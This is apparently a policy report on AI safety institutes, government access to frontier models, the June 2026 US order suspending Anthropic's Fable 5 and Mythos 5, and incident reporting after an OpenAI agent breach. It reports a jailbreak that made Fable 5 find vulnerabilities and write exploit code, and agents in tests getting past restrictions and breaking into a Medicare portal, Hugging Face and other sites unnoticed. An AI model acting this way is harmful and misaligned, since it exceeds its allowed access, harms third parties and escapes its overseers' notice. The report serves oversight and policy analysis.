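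Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for this exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, which brought a local concern into a test that otherwise drew on public benchmarks. But its staff did not run the models. Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Besides the leading institutes, four others contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and Kenya's was the only one of the four with no documented run of its own. According to public records, it has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no dedicated computing power.

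Canada has no documented runs either, so poverty alone does not explain the division of labour. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The division still matters for Kenya because developers update their models often, and an institute that cannot repeat a test cannot find out whether last year's result still holds. Both exercises date from 2025, and the network has published no joint test of any model released in 2026.

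### Who sees a model before its release

The joint exercises mostly used publicly available models. To influence a release, testers need access before it happens, which requires the developer's consent. A British minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the UK's institute tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 since its founding (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some companies go further, such as Google DeepMind, which agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute for joint research (Google DeepMind, 2025).

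American testing is voluntary as well. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers often hand over versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model could do if misused. Evaluators from other parts of the American government may take part, and some tests take place in classified settings. Any improvements developers make afterwards are voluntary.

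The British institute's access looked secure in the first half of 2026. The Star reported that it was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, and that it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had also seen Anthropic's Fable model before release.

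In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute for testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in writing that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5 instead, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official's reason: "they're American companies". OpenAI, though, had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

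The American government relented in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Narayan announced that the British institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The British institute is the best-funded of its kind, yet its work depended for a month on a decision in Washington, and smaller institutes have less to bargain with.

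When the network of national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July, soon after the American order that cut off foreign users, delegates asked for earlier access to American government information before any similar action, according to Kim Myuhng-joo, head of the South Korean institute, in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Two months later, the British testers learned that they could not count on seeing the next model.

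Public documents reveal much less about what an institute may pass to other governments. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test jointly and share findings. The British institute, UK AISI, announced that it had agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings and good practice. Sharing the weaknesses of an unreleased model is harder than sharing findings about evaluation methods, because the developer supplied the model in confidence and the details could help an attacker. The Canadian institute recommends openness about the purpose and method of a test, but would withhold jailbreak techniques and data sets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NIST's description of how information moves within the American government does not mention foreign institutes. A state outside the network can expect general lessons and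 public reports, but it has no evident claim to a warning about a specific model.

### Norway's agreement with the United Kingdom

Norway does not belong to the network, but on 12 November 2026 its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, and Narayan signed a statement in Oslo, published by the Cabinet Office as the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The British institute and its Norwegian partner, AI Norway, are to share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, with the two countries' national cybersecurity authorities involved. They will also exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems.

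Norwegian officials could learn from this how to set up a test and which results to doubt, without spending years building a large laboratory. If a hospital trust in Bergen wanted to buy an AI system for triage, officials in Oslo would know what to ask the supplier. However, the statement does not offer Norway access to any model, and it could not easily have done so, because the British institute holds models on terms it has agreed with the developers. What Norway learns also depends on the British institute's own access to models, which had been in doubt only weeks before.

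The ministers only "committed to explore" cooperation in "potential areas". The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, names no budget, and makes cooperation subject to available resources. The cooperation can be judged only after a year or so, by whether AI Norway has published a test or advised a Norwegian buyer with British help.

The agreement would also be hard for a poorer country to copy. It covers computing infrastructure, semiconductors, defence and research as well as testing. Britain and Norway already had a strategic partnership, and the ministers cited clean energy among the two countries' complementary strengths. The British government therefore has reasons beyond AI safety to help Norway. Malawi could ask for the same advice, which would take few of the British institute's resources, but it has less to offer in return.

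### Whether one country's tests protect others

The case for relying on other countries' tests depends on safety spillover. There is reasonably good evidence that testing improves safeguards where institutes work closely with developers. According to the ministry's figures from December 2025, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold. Developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, and nobody has determined how much of the increase was due to the institute.

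An institute that finds a fault depends on the developer to fix it, and neither the British nor the American arrangement lets testers order a change or delay a release. Companies have good reason to fix a fault that could help someone build a weapon, because it would cause a scandal in their home countries. A model that invents medical facts in Chichewa is less likely to do so, which gives them less reason to fix it.

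Publication matters more for open-weight models, like the two in the ten-language exercise, than for hosted models, which the developer can repair quietly. People running a downloaded copy need to learn of a fault before they can act on it, and they cannot tell from a report on Model A and Model B which copies to replace. Publication also puts pressure on developers that are reluctant to act. British ministers generally decline to say which models the institute is testing. One told Parliament in January 2026 that the government gives no running commentary on the subject, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This confidentiality probably helps the institute get models early, but it leaves buyers abroad without the results.

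A fix made in English may also fail to carry over to another language. Kiswahili is the only African language in either of the two later exercises, and Norwegian is in neither. Vij and colleagues advise developers to test especially in the languages that a model officially supports. But one of the two models they tested officially supported only English, so its developer could follow this advice without ever testing in Chichewa.

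Builder countries have one selfish reason to care about this gap. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, an attacker in Chicago can use a translation program to get the answer. Institutes that worry about weapons and cyberattacks should therefore test in many languages to protect their own countries. This reason does not extend to testing for accuracy, because a model that gives someone in Lilongwe the wrong drug dose does not harm people in the country that built it.

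Someone closer to the patients therefore has to test for accuracy. Adan and colleagues want members of joint exercises to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, and they ask international bodies to pay for lasting institutions in Africa instead of single projects. Their twelve African case studies also suggest that starting need not be expensive. SAfriSenti, a South African language project, had no outside funding. It ran its evaluations on university hardware and some rented computing, and volunteers labeled the data. A university in Malawi could take the public prompts, replace many of them with questions that nurses ask, and test an open-weight model with a few Chichewa speakers as graders. It would learn more about that model's answers in Chichewa than it could from any published joint exercise, though it would still have to persuade the developer to act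 on its findings.

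## The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest systems. The company switched both systems off for everyone, and the order lasted 18 days. Japan had negotiated access to an earlier Anthropic model weeks before, and other governments tried to negotiate after the order took effect, so the case is a good test of what such talks can achieve.

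### From wider access to none

Access had been widening before the order. In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, so that they could find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, such as power, water and health providers, and each had to meet its security requirements first. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Eight are European, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and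 South Korea.

Japan gained access through talks between governments. Its finance minister said on 2 June that Tokyo had agreed with the US Treasury that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions would take part (Financial Services Agency, 2026). The US treasury secretary had promised access in about two weeks, and it came in the third week. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access.

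On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

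Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order three days after the release. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

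Accounts differ on whether the order affected Mythos Preview, the earlier model that foreign partners had just received. Anthropic says it did not. But The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European members of Glasswing lost access without notice. It lists ENISA among them, although ENISA may not yet have started.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained barred. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited. On 30 June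 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to get back Mythos 5, the most capable version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced its return only for the approved American organisations and said that the company was still coordinating with the government on the international ones. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, after what TNW describes as months of talks, although the formal control had already ended.

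### How an export control reaches a hosted model

Export controls were designed for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave a country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes lists of controlled items and the destinations for which they need a licence. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which the bureau can send to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect without a public rule or comment period.

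He cited two legal grounds. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

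The harder question is whether anything was exported. A user in Lilongwe sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

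One possible defence of the order relies on distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. If a competitor can copy the model's abilities this way, giving it access may amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a good reply. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. It is hard to see why access to an AI model should count as a release when copying the model is similarly laborious.

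Under the same rules, the order also affected people in the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter covered deemed exports, so a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa needed a licence, just like someone in Toronto.

A provider can block most users in a country by checking where their internet connections come from. Nationality is much harder to check, because an email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship. Many people also use a model indirectly, through a hospital's records system or a programmer's tools, and the provider sees only the organisation's account. Because the order applied immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, the company had to cut off Americans as well to be sure of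 complying.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later. Foreign governments therefore cannot count on American law to prevent another such order, even if the legal arguments against it are strong.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced a new series of models, GPT-5.6, but gave them only to a small group of partners. The company explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the models to the American government beforehand, had told the government who the partners were, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20.

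Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment say the government barred the public release. OpenAI says it accepted a government request because this seemed the quickest way to a general release. It also objected that such a process kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners" and said it should not become the long-term default. The government later dropped the limits.

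A request is harder for outsiders to challenge than an order. Anthropic's customers could point to a letter and contest it in court, but OpenAI had agreed to the delay. Users abroad also had less to complain about, since they were waiting for a model they had never had. The preview covered the whole series, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest model. A ministry with little money would be more likely to use Luna than Sol, the flagship whose hacking skills had attracted attention.

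### What foreign governments did

The European Commission reacted first. Within two days of the order, it was assessing the effects on users in the EU and had warned that export controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation on frontier AI and said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission also opened talks with the White House, which had produced no public result by 25 June.

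The British government was more guarded in public. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords only that the government was "in touch with the US Government" and monitoring the situation, according to the UK Parliament record. In private, the prime minister's office spent days asking for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites one anonymous Telegraph source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment, and no exemption followed. The British safety institute had early access to both models, but this did not help British users keep them.

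Japan's finance minister, by contrast, complained on 16 June that Washington owed Tokyo a precise official explanation and had not given one. The minister said the G7 summit in Évian, France, would probably discuss the matter the next day. In the same remarks, published by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), the minister worried that releasing the two models globally, even for three days, might have increased the risks. Japan therefore had reason to want both restrictions on the models and access to them for its own institutions.

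The Indian government appears not to have protested publicly, although organisations in India had joined Glasswing ten days before the order. French leaders called for more state support for Mistral AI, France's main developer of frontier models. Singapore set out its position only after the order had ended, in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Continued Frontier AI Access for Singapore* (2026). The ministry did not oppose such orders, and opposition from a country of Singapore's size would have been pointless. It told parliament that frontier models help with specialised work such as cybersecurity, that most other uses can rely on models already available, and that Singapore would spread its purchases across several providers.

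### What ended the order

The evidence points mainly to Anthropic's own talks with Washington. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the government had spent the past two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic gave a similar account, saying it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CAISI researchers had examined the old and new safeguards.

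Anthropic also made several commitments, none of them to a foreign government. It promised to give the American government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so officials could test both the models and their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share threat intelligence before publishing it, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

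The order in which users regained access supports this explanation. The organisations approved on 26 June were American, whereas allied institutions would probably have been among the first exceptions if their governments had persuaded Washington. American officials had also indicated to Britain that any reversal would more likely apply globally than to one ally. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cites people close to the British talks who expected a deal with technology companies to restore access everywhere, which is roughly what happened.

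Diplomacy may still have helped a little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Donald Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump later said he no longer regarded the company as a national security threat. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* records that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also met Amodei there. But pressure was also building inside the United States. Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to explain itself, a trade association representing Amazon, Apple and Google objected, and a customer had sued. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle, since it was preparing to go public.

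Users abroad gained a safeguard from a settlement they had no part in, a clear case of safety spillover. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which affects foreign users too. The system sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### A ministry without Fable 5

Suppose that Malawi's health ministry runs the nurses' service in Chichewa and had set it to use Anthropic's newest model automatically. The service moved to Fable 5 on 10 June. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 pm Lilongwe time on 12 June, and the nurses had no service for the 18 days from 13 to 30 June. Suppose also that they would have asked 4,000 questions a day, or 72,000 over the period, and that Fable 5 would have answered 4% of them wrongly.

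The ministry could return to an older hosted model, Opus 4.8. Changing the setting takes minutes, but in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check first whether data rules, promises to users or validation procedures require a new review. If the ministry has 500 test questions and a nurse needs three minutes to check each answer, the review would take 25 hours, or two days for two nurses. This example assumes that Opus 4.8 is wrong 6% of the time.

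An open-weight model would need more work. The ministry would have to find computers, install the model, connect it to the service and test it, which might take eight days. If it had done this in advance, the model could take over the same night. This example assumes that the best open-weight model can do in June about what the best hosted models could do in February, and that it answers 9% of questions in Chichewa wrongly. Waiting requires no preparation, but it leaves nurses with only a handbook or a colleague to consult.

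| Fallback | Questions unanswered | Wrong answers beyond those Fable 5 would give | What could still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, after two days of checks | 8,000 | 1,280 | An American order covering older models |
| Open-weight model, set up in eight days | 32,000 | 2,000 | Loss of rented computers abroad |
| Open-weight model, prepared in advance | 0 | 3,600 | Loss of rented computers abroad |
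| Waiting for Fable 5 | 72,000 | 0 | A longer order |

These figures are invented, but the comparison would hold for many services. The older hosted model is the best choice for a short interruption. It was Anthropic's leading public model until 9 June, so the ministry probably had test results for it from the week before. A cutoff after a year on Fable 5 would be more damaging, because staff would have rebuilt the service around abilities that only the newer model had, and the provider might have retired the old one.

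The fallbacks also differ greatly in price. OpenAI charges $5 for every million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Sol and $30 for every million it produces, so 72,000 questions with about 1,000 tokens in each direction would cost $2,520. A server for one of the largest open-weight models can cost several hundred thousand dollars, though renting one is much cheaper. A smaller open model would run on cheaper machines but make more mistakes.

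Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but relying on them also carries political risks. According to TechRepublic, the American government has considered blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, which could make some cloud companies reluctant to run their models. In the Lords debate of 16 June, a peer who advises Britain's national AI institute warned against relying on Chinese open models and proposed training a British one instead, but Malawi could not easily train its own.

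Nobody at the ministry knew on 13 June that the interruption would last 18 days. The ministry could sensibly have switched routine questions to Opus 4.8 after checking its answers, and stopped answering questions about doses until Fable 5 returned. Nurses who get no answer will look in the handbook, but they may act on a wrong answer without checking it.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

How much a government should spend on such fallbacks depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his colleagues sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by the frontier premium, meaning how far cheaper and open models lag behind it.

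Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World", and they regard the June order as an early sign of it. In this scenario, a few companies use huge amounts of computing power to build much better models, and they learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so American systems pull further ahead of Chinese ones. National security agencies then press for tighter limits on distribution. Allies may negotiate access for their government agencies, but the public gets little access to the strongest systems.

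The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". "Tiered Access" best fits slow progress with a large gap, where a leading country could ration access to its models among friendly countries without much fear that others would catch up. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small gap. Good models would be widely available, and countries would fall behind if their firms and ministries were slow to use them. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small gap. A country could take its time and gain by adopting AI well, and a cutoff like the one in June would be a nuisance.

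The evidence from June is mixed on how far other models lag behind Anthropic's. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Fable 5 therefore had no advantage over it on that task, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this. But on 2 June the company expected many other developers to need 6 to 12 months to build models in the same class as Mythos. A user country that lost access might therefore lose almost nothing in answering nurses' questions but a great deal in defending its networks.

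For most of these futures, Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend that countries gain a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They also advise governments to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear. The Netherlands has such a position because its company ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory needs. Malawi has no such position, and its realistic options are to use several suppliers, have a tested open model and perhaps join an American or Chinese grouping.

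Britain has more resources to respond with, and the order sharpened its debate about access to foreign technology. A House of Commons committee warned in July that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. The government was already spending £500 million on British AI companies and £1.1 billion on a plan for AI hardware. Ministers said the aim was leverage over parts of the industry that other countries cannot do without, which is close to the Carnegie advice.

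### The American security case

The American government feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models and that hackers could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not specify the danger in his letter, but Anthropic's publications make it plausible. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who bypassed all of them would have access to those capabilities.

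Anthropic had also given officials a reason to doubt the safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that releasing Mythos-level skills to the public would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. By then it had doubled the staff working on the problem, and testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Still, an official who had read the 2 June statement and then saw Amazon's report might reasonably have wanted to stop the model before investigating.

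The shutdown was reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid, because Anthropic could switch the hosted model back on after 18 days. If the danger was real, the order also protected the countries it excluded, many of which have weaker defences.

The danger described in the report was small by comparison. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including models already on sale around the world, so attackers lost little when Fable 5 was removed. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling a model for each narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Its claim that weaker models matched the result would be more convincing if an independent tester had published the same finding.

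Nationality was also a poor guide to risk. The order treated a Canadian hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service, and on paper it left an American criminal free to use the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the process before a House committee in July, saying that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Before the order forced a worldwide shutdown, those agencies might have pointed out the practical problem of checking citizenship.

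The security case is therefore a better argument for a short pause than for a rule about foreigners. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control once it has identified the technical features that concern it. That rule could set a level of hacking ability above which a model needs a licence. A ministry in Lilongwe would have no vote on the level, but it could read the rule before choosing a model for a service.

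## The breach of an Australian health portal by an OpenAI agent

On 18 June 2026, while the American order against Anthropic's newest models was still in force, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and opened non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Australia kept its access to OpenAI's models but did not receive timely incident notification, which means telling an affected or exposed government about a serious failure or misuse of an AI system.

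### From the breach to the announcement

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information it saw included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and ministers described the impact as minor.

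OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company later said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In early September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

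Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, received the warning at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an email inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

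Of the 84 days, 55 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach and 29 afterwards. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened only the second period. The first would have been shorter only if OpenAI had noticed what its agent was doing or Services Australia had noticed the intruder. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

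### Other agent incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. Agents had also posted lists of links on a dormant wiki for German software developers from 24 May, according to a timeline on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

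Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models, also made a mistake. It meant to isolate a hacking exercise from the internet but left it connected. The exercise's target had an invented name that matched a real website, and the model broke into that site (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's agents have also hacked outside organisations, though the company told the Australian hearing that it had found no case involving the country's government websites. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

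An agent can harm an organisation that has never used AI. During a test in California, an agent could accidentally access a Malawian clinic's patient records, whether or not the clinic had an account with OpenAI. A country therefore cannot protect itself from such accidents by avoiding foreign models.

OpenAI has changed some of its practices since the breach. Kwon said that the company now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm if a model misuses the internet. This protects websites everywhere, so it is a form of safety spillover. He also said that OpenAI would now warn people before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, down from 84 days. But OpenAI was facing an Australian parliamentary inquiry at the time,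 and a ministry in Lilongwe might not be warned as quickly.

### Who had a duty to tell Australia

OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia could have reported the breach on 18 June, because neither knew of it then.

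OpenAI could have reported the breach in August. According to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), Australia had recently begun requiring firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Such duties apply to the organisation whose systems are breached. The government had not yet extended them to AI companies whose products cause a breach, though technology policy experts expected it to. If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, it would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

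Once the email arrived, any remaining duty lay with Services Australia. Australian privacy law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information, and requires the organisation to tell the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. The agent appears not to have reached any personal information. Officials told their minister that the breach had no regulatory implications.

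American federal law imposed no duty at any of these steps, although members of Congress have introduced a bill on reporting dangerous AI behaviour. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, but the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Intrusion into a statistics portal would probably not qualify, and the law does not require anyone to tell a foreign government.

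Australia could not rely on contract law either. A hospital that buys an AI service can insist on a clause requiring the supplier to report breaches of the hospital's data. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in this test, so it had no such clause to invoke.

The European Union is the main exception. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets the deadlines, which Fortune (2026) gives as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident, but would not say when. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to share reports with governments outside the Union.

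### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

Governments wrote a treaty for a similar problem in 1986. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radioactivity. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later.

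The duty begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. It covers accidents at state facilities and at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. The state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that are or may be physically affected. The state first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds the cause, likely development and measurements as they become available. Each member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps the list.

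Under an equivalent treaty for AI, the United States would have had to warn Australia, because OpenAI is under American jurisdiction. But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and no federal law requires companies to report such incidents to it. The treaty would also have to define carefully which incidents require a warning. If it copied the nuclear requirement that an accident could matter for safety in another country, the Medicare breach might not qualify, and neither would most near misses.

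The convention's record is mixed. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, but weeks later South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it first. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no state reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. The state where an accident happens judges whether it is significant enough to report, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report.

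Monitoring stations can detect radioactive releases that the responsible government has not reported, as they did in 1986 and 2017. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed its agent on the Medicare portal, so a treaty on AI incidents would depend even more on the reporting party's honesty and its ability to find its own failures.

### What governments have proposed

In October an Australian parliamentary committee urged the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. It promised a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly to the regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI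 crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The duty to report is less settled than some coverage suggested. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", whereas CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. Ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027 and have not fixed the reporting period. They have also not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

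A company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason not to look for incidents. To avoid this, the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, would bar regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must hand over about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise companies for what they found. This seems a sensible compromise, although regulators may struggle to find their own evidence when the company holds most of the records.

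The agencies' review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. Existing law remains largely untested. The police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A penalty would go to the Australian state and would not compensate an injured country elsewhere. Compensation is closer to what Barbados is demanding when it calls for developers to pay for damage.

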